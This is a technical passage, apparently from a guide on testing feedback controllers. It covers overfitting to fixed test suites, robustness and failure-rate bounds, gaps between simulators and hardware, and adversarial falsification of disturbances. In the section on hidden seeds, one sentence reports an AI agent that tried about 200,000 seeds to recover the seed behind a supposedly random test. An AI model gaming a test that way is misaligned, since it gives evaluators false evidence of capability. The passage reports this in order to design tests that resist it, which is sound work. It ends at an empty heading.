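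All these figures are self-reported. The scores of 42.206 and 18.29 are averages over 5,000 routes.

The 42.206 measures how well an ordinary learned controller copes with noise it cannot predict. The entrant trained the policy to imitate a PID controller, then improved it with PPO. Its inputs include the car's recent behaviour and the next 50 steps of the planned path, but not the random numbers. The entrant also tried to train a network to imitate the commands found by the search, but it couldn't fit them because the best command depends on the next draw. This failure makes it unlikely that the policy had memorised the draws, though rerunning the policy with new seeds would test this more directly.

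The 18.29 measures how low the cost can go when someone tailors every command to one known sequence of draws. It is 57% lower than the policy's cost, but it is weak evidence of how those commands would perform on the same routes with different draws. The entrant did not submit this solution, reasoning that solving for known draws "isn't really a controller". The search is still useful as a benchmark, like the ideal MPC in the cart-pole tests by Schulte and colleagues.

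The 10–11 is the policy's tracking and jerk cost in an easier simulator that always returns the most probable acceleration. The entrant attributes the other 30 or so points of the policy's cost to the sampling. That estimate is reasonable, but the two parts don't necessarily add up in a feedback loop through a nonlinear model. The search reduced the cost by about 24 points, some of which may have come from better tracking instead of from avoiding the noise.

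According to the post, the solutions the entrant has seen with a cost below 40 use this kind of search on each route. Ranking by cost alone would therefore place solutions tailored to fixed draws above controllers that could also handle new draws.

Another submission used the simulator itself rather than the known draws. A version submitted in February 2026 scored about 42.5. At every step, it took 16 candidate commands from the policy and tried each one five steps ahead in the contest's simulator. A controller in a real car would have no exact simulator of the car for testing commands. The entrant later removed this planner. The policy scored 43.7 without it, and a further change to the training brought the score to 42.2.

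The entrant also wonders whether a network with memory could detect patterns in the noise and anticipate it. This would count as better control if the patterns came from the way real cars respond, but learning patterns in the random number generator would help only in this contest.

### Pushing a humanoid robot

A controller designed with knowledge of the test's draws is clearly fitted to the test, but it is harder to judge one whose training conditions were moved closer to the test. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) built a simple device that pulls repeatably on Digit, a humanoid robot. A falling weight pulls on a rope attached to the standing robot at a height of 122 centimetres, and a microcontroller releases the rope after a set time. They pulled from the front, back and both sides, with five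 trials for each setting, and stopped at the first fall to protect the robot.

Their first learned controller had unexpected weaknesses. It failed the strongest backward push, and it sometimes survived a strong sideways push but fell after a weaker one. The researchers suspected the training pushes and changed them. Multiplying force by duration gives the impulse, which is a better measure of how hard a brief push is to withstand:

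| | Force | Duration | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 200–800 N | 0.02 s | 4–16 N·s |
| Test | 79–214 N | 0.2–0.5 s | 16–107 N·s |
| Second training | 20–200 N | 0.2–0.5 s | 4–100 N·s |

In the first training, the largest impulse from a single push was about the same as the smallest in the test. The second training covered almost the whole test range, and the resulting controller passed every test. It also withstood an extra push from every direction of 258 newtons for half a second, the most the device could deliver.

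One reading is that the robot really did become better at standing. It had not been trained on long pushes, the test revealed this weakness, and further training corrected it. The robot could not have memorised the noise, because real pushes vary. The extra push was 21% stronger than the strongest in the original test and 29% stronger than the largest force in the training range. This is good evidence of some margin, but if the training range applied separately to each axis, combined pushes in training could have been stronger still.

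The controller may instead have learned to handle this particular device. The test covered only a standing robot, pulled at one height for up to half a second. The second round of training also left out the short, hard shoves used in the first, so the new controller may have become worse at handling them. With only five trials per setting, a controller could also pass by luck. One with a 10% chance of falling on each push has a 59% chance of passing all five.

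Further experiments could tell the two readings apart:

- **New pushes for both controllers.** The researchers could pull at other heights, diagonally or while the robot walks. If the new controller keeps its lead, the improvement extends beyond the original test.
- **The old training pushes.** A simulated test with 800 newtons for 0.02 seconds would reveal whether the new controller had lost an ability the first one had.
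- **A gap in the training range.** Another controller could train on long pushes from the front and back only, then face sideways ones. If it passes, it has learned something more general than the test settings.
- **One change at a time.** The second training also gave the robot longer to carry out each command. Keeping the command lengths fixed and training with several seeds would isolate the effect of the pushes.

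The results suggest a real improvement for long pushes to a standing robot, mainly because the controller passed the stronger extra test. However, the researchers had used the original test results to redesign the training, so a perfect score on that test is weaker evidence than it would be for a controller developed without them. An independent check now needs a different range of pushes.

### Hidden seeds, new seeds and withheld signals

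Each way of fitting a controller to the tests needs its own remedy. Keeping the seeds secret prevents developers from tailoring commands to the random draws. The organisers must then run the tests themselves, as CARLA's do on rented servers, which costs them money. An entrant whose controller fails also cannot replay the run to find out why. Developers can still learn about a hidden test from their scores. CARLA slows this down by limiting each team to 20 submissions a month, but over a year a team can still make 240 submissions and keep the best.

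The seeds also have to be impossible to guess. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried about 200,000 seeds until it found the one behind a supposedly random test. The steering simulator reduces each file name to one of 10,000 seeds. Even if the organisers hid the names, a program could compare the first few responses with the sequences from all 10,000 seeds and perhaps work out which seed was in use.

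Publishing new seeds with each release of a suite makes memorised draws useless and removes the part of an earlier winner's score that came from luck with the old seeds. Developers can still replay failures from the current release. But an unchanged controller's score can also change between releases. To measure this shift, the organisers have to run a few unchanged reference controllers on both releases.

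Varying when disturbances start exposes controllers that rely on a fixed start time. If the step of 1 in the small plant always begins at step 10, a controller with K = 4 that adds −1 to its command from step 10 onwards will keep the state at 0. If the disturbance begins at step 20 instead, the same controller pushes the state to −0.2 before the disturbance arrives. Controllers could exploit a fixed start time in many tests, including the steps and impulses in the cart-pole tests by Glossop and colleagues. Varying the start time takes almost no extra work, as long as time-based measures such as settling time start when the disturbance does.

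None of these measures helps much if the suite contains only a few kinds of disturbance and the controller has trained on all of them. In that case, the tester has to withhold a whole family of signals, such as sawtooth waves or gusts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends separate sets of conditions for training, validation and the final test, and advises holding out entire situations, such as link failures in a network, as well as seeds. GRAIC, a contest for simulated racing cars, used different scenarios in the competition from those available during development. According to Galois' *The Challenge*, an entrant's account, the purpose was to penalize overfitting.

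A withheld family of signals can serve as an unseen test only once, because developers know which signals to train on after the results come out. The organisers therefore need a supply of new families. It is also unfair to penalise a controller for failing on a withheld signal outside its stated operating range, so the organisers should publish the range even if they keep the signals secret.

### Public suites and random evaluation

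The main advantages of a public fixed suite are that anyone can check a published result by replaying it exactly, and that shared random draws make comparisons between controllers more precise. According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), researchers who simulate learning systems do not routinely use shared draws to gain this precision. Random evaluation, which draws new scenarios for every test, is harder to exploit and can estimate average performance over a range of conditions, but it usually needs more runs to detect a small difference between controllers.

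These advantages are compatible because shared draws help even if nobody knows them in advance, while memorisation requires knowing them. An organiser can therefore generate new seeds after entries close, use them for every controller, and publish them with the results so that anyone can replay the tests.

Fixed scenarios can also support a narrower claim than random ones. *Memory or a Clock?* compares two kinds of network on a fixed set of test maps. Because both kinds faced the same maps, variation between maps adds no uncertainty to the comparison on that set, but it is the main source of uncertainty about how they would compare on other maps. To claim that one controller is better in general, developers need more scenarios, drawn from a wider range.

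Developers can sensibly use the public suite for development and regression tests and base claims about performance on new draws. Running a controller on both also directly measures how much it has been fitted to the noise. For example, if new seeds change a controller's cost on a steering route by a standard deviation of 20, an average over 5,000 routes has a standard error of about 0.28, and the difference between the public-seed and new-seed averages has a standard error of about 0.4. An increase in average cost of more than about one point on the new seeds would then be a clear warning. No increase would suggest that the controller had not memorised the draws, though it could still depend on the suite's choice of signals.

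## What a pass says about conditions that were not tested

Even a controller that nobody has fitted to the suite has been tested only under the suite's conditions. How much its passes imply about other conditions depends on what else the tester knows. If the loop is linear, the tester can calculate many other runs from a single one. If the scenarios are drawn at random from the conditions of use, the tester can use the number of passes to put a limit on the failure rate. If neither is true, a pass is good evidence about the tested scenario and weaker evidence about similar ones.

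### Predicting other runs from one step test

In a linear loop with a fixed plant, doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and the response to two disturbances together is the sum of the responses to each. This is called *superposition*. Any signal can be treated as a series of steps up and down, so a tester who has recorded the response to one step can calculate the response to any other signal at the same entry point.

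Take the small plant with K = 4, a perfect sensor and a pulse of 1 that lasts two time steps. The pulse is a step up at time 0 plus a step down at time 2:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the step up | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.1875 |
| Response to the step down | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.0375 |

An actual run with the pulse gives exactly the numbers in the last row.

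The tester can also calculate the worst disturbance of a given size. A one-step pulse of 1 moves the state by 0.1, then 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which adds up to 0.2. In the worst case, the effects of the disturbance all add up in the same direction, so no disturbance between −1 and 1 can push the state beyond 0.2.

With K = 14, the effects of the pulse are 0.1, −0.05, 0.025 and so on. Their absolute values also add up to 0.2, but a disturbance has to change direction at every time step to move the state that far. A step of 1 moves it by only 0.1. Someone who looked only at the peak of the step test would conclude that K = 14 is twice as good against any disturbance of this size, although the worst case is the same for both values of K.

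These calculations are no longer valid if the plant changes. They also don't carry over to disturbances that enter the loop at a different point. For example, a tester can't work out the response to a sensor error from the response to a step disturbance without also knowing how the controller reacts to its readings.

### How saturation breaks the prediction

Now limit the actuator to commands between −2 and 2, and keep K = 4:

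| Step disturbance | Predicted error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Holding the state at 0.6 against a step of 3 would take a command of −2.4, but the actuator stops at −2. This leaves a net push of 1, and the state settles at 1.0. The errors from separate disturbances also don't add, since disturbances of 1 and 2 cause errors of 0.2 and 0.4 on their own but an error of 1.0 together.

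A short test would show only part of this error. While the actuator is at its limit, the gap to the final value shrinks by 10% per time step instead of 50%, so the state reaches only 0.77 after ten time steps.

An engineer can easily allow for this break by looking up the actuator's limit. The command reaches 2 when the state reaches 0.5. Disturbances between −2.5 and 2.5 never push the state further than that, so the linear prediction is exact for all of them, however they vary over time.

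A trained network can add breaks of its own at places no data sheet mentions. Many networks consist of units that output zero below some threshold and follow a straight line above it. Suppose that training adds one such unit to the small plant's controller:

u[k] = −4 y[k] + 6 max(0, y[k] − 0.25)

This controller is identical to the old one for readings below 0.25, but above that its command grows in the wrong direction as the error grows. With a step of 1.2, the state settles at 0.24, within the usual limit of 0.3, so the controller passes. With a step of 1.3, the state should settle at 0.26, but it crosses 0.25 at time step 5 and 0.3 at time step 12. Without an actuator limit, it would be near 4 by time step 50. The run with a step of 1.2 does not reveal this fault. Training could easily leave such a fault in place if the state rarely went above 0.25.

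The table-tennis network described earlier has 130 inputs and 896 hidden units. Each unit can change the slope of the control law somewhere in the input space, and there are far too many input combinations to test them all.

### Detecting breaks by scaling a test

The simplest check is to repeat a scenario at several sizes and divide each record by the size of the disturbance. In a linear loop, the scaled records coincide. In the saturated plant, steps of 0.5, 1 and 2 all give a scaled error of 0.2, while a step of 4 gives 0.5. The tester has to switch off any sensor noise or scale it by the same factor, because unscaled noise would also make the records differ.

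Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a more general method. They scale a moving target instead of a disturbance:

r(t) = α φ(γ t)

Here φ is a repeating shape such as a square wave, α sets its height, and γ sets its speed. A linear loop responds to each frequency only at that frequency, so the method treats any other frequency in the output as a sign of nonlinearity. The *degree of non-linearity* is the largest component of the output at a frequency that was absent or small in the target, divided by the largest component of the target.

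Their introductory example is a simulated drone that has to change altitude in a square wave. Its thrust cannot exceed 2 in either direction, and everything else is linear:

| Height of the wave | Period | Thrust limit reached | Degree of non-linearity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | No | 0.05 | Follows the target |
| 0.6 | 1 | No | 0.06 | Target moves too fast to follow |
| 1.5 | 10 | Yes, for a short time | 0.01 | Follows the target |
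| 3.5 | 5 | Yes, for longer | 0.16 | Triangle wave that overshoots to 4.5 |

The researchers attribute the differences among the three low values to numerical noise. In the third run, the motors reach their limit but the drone still follows its target, so reaching a limit is not in itself a failure. The researchers call the set of scenarios in which the design assumptions hold, or fail harmlessly, the *design scope*. The most useful stress tests use scenarios near the edge of this scope.

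They applied the method to a drone, an electric motor in five configurations and a light aircraft. The tests kept the actuators at their limits for between 0% and 95% of the time. The method also uses expected patterns, for example that larger and faster targets should increase the degree of non-linearity. A tester can check such a pattern without knowing the correct output of any single run. Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2025) write in a replication report with the same title that three such patterns held in most of the tests.

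All these controllers were conventional. The method should also work with a learned controller, since it needs only the inputs and outputs, but a tester who found a high degree of non-linearity could not tell whether the network or the plant caused it. The expected patterns are also less dependable with learned controllers, as the uneven results in the racing benchmark showed.

### How many random passes limit the failure rate

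Random sampling supports a claim about untested conditions without any assumption about linearity. Suppose that a controller fails in a fraction e of the conditions of use, and that a tester draws n scenarios independently from those conditions. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − e)ⁿ. If that is no more than c, a controller with a failure rate of e or higher would rarely get through. Solving for n gives

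n ≥ ln(1/c) / ln(1/(1 − e))

For a failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, e = 0.01 and c = 0.05:

1. ln(1/0.05) = 2.996.
2. ln(1/0.99) = 0.01005.
3. 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 passes.

| Passes without a failure | Failure rate below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After n passes with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n if n is more than about 30. The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that a particular controller is good. If many controllers with failure rates of 1% or more were put through a test with a 1% limit, at most 5% of them would pass.

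A tester who wants to allow one failure must decide that in advance and needs 473 runs to support the same claim. If the tester retrains the controller after a failure, testing the new version requires new draws.

The draws also have to be independent. Mahajan and colleagues' 4,200 simulated drone flights apparently reused disturbance seeds, so they cannot count as 4,200 independent draws. Even if their ten successful real flights were independent, they would only show that the failure rate in that fan-made wind was below 26%.

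A failure rate per run can make a controller look more reliable than it is. If each run is a 14-second flight, a 1% failure rate means one failure every 23 minutes of flight. For events as rare as the reference gusts in the aviation rule, which occur once in 70,000 flight hours, prescribing the gust is much more practical than waiting for one in random testing. Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than that would take about 210,000 hours without a failure, or 24 years of continuous flight.

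### Why hand-picked scenarios don't earn this limit

The calculation assumes that each run has a chance e of failing, which is true only if the tester draws the scenarios at random from the conditions in question. Suppose that the small plant with K = 4 faces steps of any size from 0 to 2 in use, all equally likely. It breaks the limit of 0.3 when the step is above 1.5, so its failure rate is 25%. A tester who picks 20 steps between 0.1 and 1.4 will see 20 passes, but would be wrong to claim a failure rate below 14%. With 20 random draws, the chance of no failures would be 0.3%.

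Most of the suites described so far consist of chosen scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5's 39 passes in Alhazmi's tests are good evidence about the 13 scenarios Alhazmi chose, but they don't give a failure rate for a working plant. They would put that rate below about 7% only if the scenarios had been drawn at random.

A hand-picked scenario can still be more informative than a random one when the tester knows something about the loop. In the linear plant, one pass with a step of 1.5 guarantees a pass for every smaller disturbance, which no number of random runs could do. This guarantee depends on the plant being linear.

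The limit on the failure rate also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If the steps at one site are spread evenly from 0 to 1.5, the same plant passes every time. At another site, where they are spread evenly from 0 to 3, it fails half the time, and the tester could not learn this from 299 passes at the first site. If the same conditions occur at both sites, and none is more than three times as likely at the second, a failure rate below 1% at the first site means one below 3% at the second. This limit does not cover conditions that never occurred at the first site.

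### Tuning on the random scenarios themselves

Scenario theory deals with controllers that someone has tuned on the same random scenarios that are supposed to vouch for them. If the tuning adjusts p numbers and the result meets the requirement in all n scenarios, the condition for n becomes

Σ C(n, i) eⁱ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ c, with the sum running from i = 0 to p − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of n. With one adjustable number, the formula reduces to the earlier one, and 299 scenarios are enough for a 1% bound at 95% confidence. Two adjustable numbers require 473 scenarios, and three require 628.

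The standard result requires a convex problem, which roughly means that the function being minimized has no local minima other than the global minimum. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Even if the formula applied, the 235,000 weights and biases of the table-tennis network would require more than 23 million scenarios. Finishing training, freezing the network and then testing it on new draws requires far fewer scenarios. This method suits learned controllers well because the 299 passes are enough whatever the size of the network.

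### Untested values of a quantity the simulator includes

The easiest untested conditions to check are new values of something the simulator already models, such as a heavier robot or stronger noise. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) ran an early and thorough set of such tests in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At the time, researchers usually judged learned controllers by their reward under the training conditions. The table shows the average reward of a simulated two-legged walker trained with PPO, over 12 training runs with 20 test runs each. The right-hand half shows the results when training included the same kind of variation at level 0.2.

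| Variation in the test | Trained without, test level 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Trained with, test level 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on observations | 3,724 | 2,522 | 938 | 3,683 | 3,036 | 1,304 |
| Noise on actions | 3,679 | 2,096 | 920 | 3,597 | 3,044 | 1,952 |
| Plant changes at every time step | 3,756 | 3,134 | 2,529 | 3,762 | 3,225 | 2,660 |
| Plant changes once per run | 3,725 | 3,229 | 2,462 | 3,418 | 2,985 | 2,468 |

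Training with observation or action noise helped, even when the test noise was twice the training level. But a good result at a noise level of 0.2 did not carry over to 0.4. Even the controller trained with observation noise lost more than half its reward when that noise rose from 0.2 to 0.4. Training on varied plants did not clearly help this walker, though it often helped across the full set of five tasks.

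Zhao and colleagues also compared seven variants of PPO and found that a higher reward in training usually went with less robustness. The correlation was negative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and variation, and was −0.95 for the simulated cheetah with observation noise. With only seven variants, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only three of the 20 were that strong. The general warning is sound, but the study does not establish that better training scores normally cause worse robustness.

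The algorithms in that study are now old, but some controllers also did badly outside their training conditions in more recent tests by Gu and colleagues and in *LIBERO-PRO*. Newer robot-arm models do handle the noise in *LIBERO-Plus* much better.

### How far the plant can deviate before a controller fails

A tester can ask how large a change the controller tolerates instead of testing a few new values. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a controller's robustness as the largest set of plant parameters for which it always meets a requirement written in signal temporal logic. That set usually can't be calculated exactly. They therefore look for the smallest change that causes a violation, because small changes are more likely in practice.

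The main experiments varied two parameters of each plant, such as the mass of a vehicle and the acceleration of the car ahead. One method drew three sets of 100 random pairs of values. For each pair, an inner search looked for the worst run. The other method concentrated on promising regions. The table combines the three random sets, and its last two columns give the smallest change from the normal plant that either method found to cause a violation. The farthest violations found were at a distance of about 0.7.

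| Plant | Random pairs with a violation, conventional | Random pairs with a violation, learned | Closest violation, conventional | Closest violation, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 9% | 22% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Lunar lander | 24% | 33% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Cruise control | 0.3% | 18% | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Water tank | 36% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Engine fuel control | 0% | 0% | None found | None found |

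The conventional controllers tolerated more in three of the five plants, and the learned controller did better on the water tank. Each row compares one learned controller with one conventional one, and the percentages depend on the parameter ranges the researchers chose. The results therefore describe these controllers, not learned controllers in general.

In the cruise-control tests, two of the three sets of 100 random pairs contained no violation for the conventional controller, while the guided search found at least one every time. With 100 passes, a tester can claim that less than 3% of the parameter range causes violations, and the combined figure of 0.3% is consistent with that. Because failures can still exist when the percentage is low, testers also search for them directly.

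Zhang and colleagues also mapped the margin by which each controller met its requirement over a 20 × 20 grid of parameter values. The conventional controllers often lost their margin gradually as the plant changed, whereas the learned ones tended to lose it abruptly. For the learned water-tank controller, the margin suddenly turned negative at an inflow rate of about 0.1. There were exceptions, such as the conventional cart-pole controller, whose margin also changed abruptly, and the researchers say these observations need further study.

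If the pattern holds, a learned controller needs test values closer together. A large margin on a passed test suggests that slightly different conditions are also safe when the margin shrinks gradually, but it is much weaker evidence when the margin can disappear abruptly. Repeating a test with the mass, friction or delay changed by a few per cent takes little effort and can reveal a nearby failure.

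### Untested combinations

A controller can pass two tests separately and fail when both conditions occur together. In the small plant with K = 4, a step disturbance of 1 moves the state to 0.2, and a sensor that reads 0.2 too low moves it to 0.16. Both results are within the limit of 0.3, but together the two conditions move the state to 0.36. Because this loop is linear, a tester could have predicted the failure by adding the two records. In a nonlinear loop, the tester would have to run the combination to find out.

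Tests can miss combinations of conditions when engineers design parts of a controller separately. Mandrioli and colleagues point out that engineers often design a drone's altitude controller separately from its horizontal ones and assume that they don't interfere with each other. But a drone loses vertical thrust when it tilts to move sideways. Engineers may also design a fast flight mode and a safe one separately and never test a switch between them in mid-flight. A single network that controls all the motors has no such division, but a tester who changes only one target at a time can still miss these interactions.

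The Tennessee Eastman plant, for example, shut down when it lost feed A at maximum production. A tester who had checked the two conditions separately could easily have missed this.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, since triples alone would take nearly a million runs. Random sampling avoids this problem because the number of runs it needs does not depend on how many quantities vary. If a tester draws the wind, load, sensor errors and target together for each run, 299 passes still support a 1% upper limit on the failure rate. The draws have to reflect which conditions occur together, because drawing wind and rain independently would produce too few storms. The sample will also probably miss a combination that occurs once in 10,000 runs, so rare combinations known to be dangerous still need their own scenarios.

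### Effects that the simulator lacks

No number of simulated runs can reveal an effect that the simulator leaves out. Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2023), in *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, measured how much this matters for the Crazyflie, a small open-source drone, by flying the same ten-second route in four set-ups:

- **Model in the loop.** A program simulates both the controller and the drone's physics.
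- **Software in the loop.** The drone's actual software runs on an emulated processor, with simulated physics.
- **Hardware in the loop.** The software runs on the drone's own processor, still with simulated physics.
- **Real flight.** Nothing is simulated.

The flights were broadly similar with the normal software, but each simulation left something out. The drone's camera cannot detect movements smaller than a pixel, which made the drone sway slightly in every set-up except the pure model. The drone rocked at take-off only in real flight, because of turbulence near the ground. The simulated runs also gave the same result every time, whereas four of 30 real flights crashed immediately. The cause was unclear, but it may have been a motion sensor with a stuck part. Thirty flights are too few to measure the crash rate well, but these crashes would not have appeared in any number of simulated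 flights.

The researchers then added ten faults to the software, one at a time. They left out the pure model because it doesn't run the drone's software.

| Fault | Software in the loop | Hardware in the loop | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor commands rounded to zero | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Starting position wrong by 1.5 metres | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Inconsistent gyroscope data | Fail | Fail | Fail |
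| Old and new values mixed in a calculation | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Conflicting definitions of the motor command | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Accelerometer bytes swapped | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Gyroscope axes swapped | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Position estimate timed by the wrong clock | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Camera timed by a different clock | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Processor clock 20% slow | Pass | Pass | Fail |

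Three of the six passes with real hardware were misleading, because the drone failed in flight with the same fault. The software set-up had one misleading pass but three false alarms. These counts depend on the faults the researchers chose, so they are not general error rates.

The hardware set-up gave a misleading pass because the simulator sent its sensor values to the software at a point after the code with the swapped bytes and axes, so that code never ran. Tests of learned controllers often have the same gap, because the simulator gives the network clean numbers in the right order. The slow clock went unnoticed in both simulations because the simulated physics ran on the same clock and slowed down with the controller.

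In the drone tests, the software set-up found two faults that the more realistic hardware set-up missed, although engineers often expect more realistic set-ups to find more faults. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still describes these set-ups as levels of increasing fidelity. Given the drone results, Mandrioli and colleagues recommend making the set-ups as different as possible, instead of making each one as detailed as possible. A fault that appears in one set-up but not in another is also easier to locate. This advice applies to finding faults, and an accurate simulator is still better for estimating how well a drone will track its target in real flight.

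The study covers one drone with a conventional controller, and the faults it examines are software errors, not gusts or sensor noise. A learned controller may depend even more on details of the simulator if it learned to exploit them. This probably happened in Raffin and colleagues' tests, where the SAC controller was fast in simulation but barely moved the real four-legged robot.

Realistic set-ups can also be slow. In a replication report on the drone study, Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2025) state that one run can take up to 12 hours in the software set-up and less than a couple of hours in the hardware set-up. At 12 hours each, the 299 passes needed to show a failure rate below 1% would take about five months on one computer, and the result would still apply only to the simulated drone. A practical compromise is to run hundreds of random scenarios in a fast simulator, repeat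 a few in each slower set-up, and investigate every case where the results differ.

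## Searching for failures the suite does not contain

Hand-picked and random scenarios can both miss a failure that occurs only when a particular disturbance arrives at a particular moment. In *falsification*, a tester looks for such failures by having an optimiser adjust the disturbance until the controller breaks a stated requirement.

### The procedure

1. Describe the disturbance by a few numbers, such as its level in each of ten time segments, and give each number an allowed range.
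2. Pick a value for each number and simulate the run.
3. Compute the margin by which the run meets the requirement, for example its robustness in signal temporal logic.
4. Pass the margin to an optimiser, which proposes new values that might lower it.
5. Repeat until the margin is negative or the budget of simulations runs out.

The optimiser needs only the margin, so the tester can treat the controller as a black box. A pass or fail result would give the optimiser much less information. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at only the first three settings, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the margin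 is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the margin is about −0.2.

Most tools use gradient-free optimisers because the margin can change abruptly, but gradients can still help when they are available. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) used them to find failures in a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, and they worked well when combined with a method that explores the whole range. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) searched for disturbances and sensor errors together, and found failures in both neural-network and model predictive controllers.

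### A search on the small plant

In the small plant with K = 4, a perfect sensor and an actuator that cannot push harder than 2, the state has to stay within 0.8 of the target for 50 time steps. The controller passes the suite's step disturbances of 1, 2 and 2.5, and extrapolating from these results suggests that it would fail only if the disturbance exceeded 4.

The search divides the run into ten segments of five time steps and allows any level from −3 to 3 in each. It starts from the suite's step of 2, changes one segment at a time and keeps each change that lowers the margin:

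| Simulation | Disturbance level in the ten segments | Largest error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in all ten | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 3, then 2 in the other nine | 0.615 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 3, 3, then 2 in the other eight | 0.773 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 3, then 2 in the other seven | 0.866 | −0.066 |

In the fourth simulation, a disturbance that never exceeds 3 breaks the requirement. The extrapolation was wrong because it ignored saturation. A plain step of just over 2.8 also breaks the requirement if it lasts for the whole run.

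A real search would waste some simulations. For example, lowering the first segment from 2 to 1 leaves the largest error at 0.4, because the state still reaches that error later in the simulation. The margin therefore doesn't change, so the optimiser can't use it to choose what to try next.

### A disturbance that reacts to the controller

Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, build a damaging disturbance during a single run instead of over many. Their generator, MOTR, computes each disturbance from the controller's last H commands:

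w[t] = M₁ u[t−1] + M₂ u[t−2] + … + M_H u[t−H]

Here w is the disturbance, u is the command, and the M's are tables of weights. The generator has a linear model of the plant but no access to the controller's internals. At each time step, it does the following:

1. It applies the disturbance and observes the controller's command.
2. It uses the plant model to estimate how much any fixed set of weights would have cost the controller so far. The cost is a weighted sum of squared states and commands.
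3. It adds a small random term to this estimate and switches to the weights with the highest result, within a limit on their size.

Ghai and colleagues prove that the shortfall between the total cost MOTR causes and the total the best fixed weights would have caused grows roughly with the square root of the run's length, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a linear plant and compares MOTR only with generators of a similar form, so it does not guarantee that MOTR will find the worst possible disturbance.

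The first experiment used 11 randomly generated linear plants, with ten starting states each and runs of 200 steps. There were three controllers: LQR, which minimises a quadratic cost, GPC, which adapts during the run, and H∞, which is designed for the worst disturbance. In the table, a score of 1 marks the generator that did the most damage:

| Disturbance | LQR | GPC | H∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
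| H∞ disturbance | 0.980 | 0.949 | 1.000 |
| Gradient method | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.998 |
| Sine wave | 0.564 | 0.540 | 0.767 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.444 | 0.438 | 0.744 |
| Random directions | 0.328 | 0.323 | 0.552 |

All the generators had the same size limit except the Gaussian one, which was slightly stronger on average. Sine waves and Gaussian noise still scored only about half as much as MOTR against LQR and GPC, so a suite built from these two signals would have badly underestimated the damage a disturbance of that size can do. The sine wave was at a slight disadvantage because the researchers chose its frequency for the plant without a controller. MOTR's lead over the H∞ disturbance is small compared with the spread of the results.

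The second experiment used wind to disturb a hovering drone in AirSim, a realistic flight simulator. MOTR and the H∞ disturbance were both effective against AirSim's own controller. Against PX4, a widely used autopilot, the H∞ disturbance was much less effective, while MOTR adapted and remained strong. The proof does not cover this result because the drone is nonlinear.

None of these controllers was a trained neural network. A more recent tool, CRLFal, also builds its input during the run, but uses reinforcement learning over repeated simulations. In the 2026 results described below, it made the car violate its speed requirement in all ten trials, after an average of 31 simulations.

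A disturbance that reacts to a controller's commands would be different for each controller. To make it a fixed scenario, a tester has to record its value at every time step and replay the recording. The recording does not react to commands, so it may do less damage to other controllers than a disturbance found by a new search against them.

### Keeping the disturbance plausible

One objection to falsification is that the worst disturbance it finds may never occur in use, even if the search limits the disturbance's size. In the ten-segment search, the disturbance could jump between −3 and 3 every five steps, which real wind or a real load might never do.

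The search needs limits on how fast the disturbance changes as well as how large it is. Ghai and colleagues let the wind change only once every 0.25 seconds, so it could oscillate at most twice per second, in line with measurements of real wind. Recorded data can also supply limits on combinations of conditions, such as how strong the wind gets when it rains.

A tester can also look for the smallest disturbance that causes a failure, as Zhang and colleagues did with changes to the plant. In the small plant, the smallest lasting step that causes a failure is about 2.8, and the tester can then check how often steps that large occur. Even an implausible disturbance can expose a real fault. If it reveals that a network pushes the wrong way above some reading, the tester can then look for a milder disturbance that reaches the same reading.

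### Nine industrial systems

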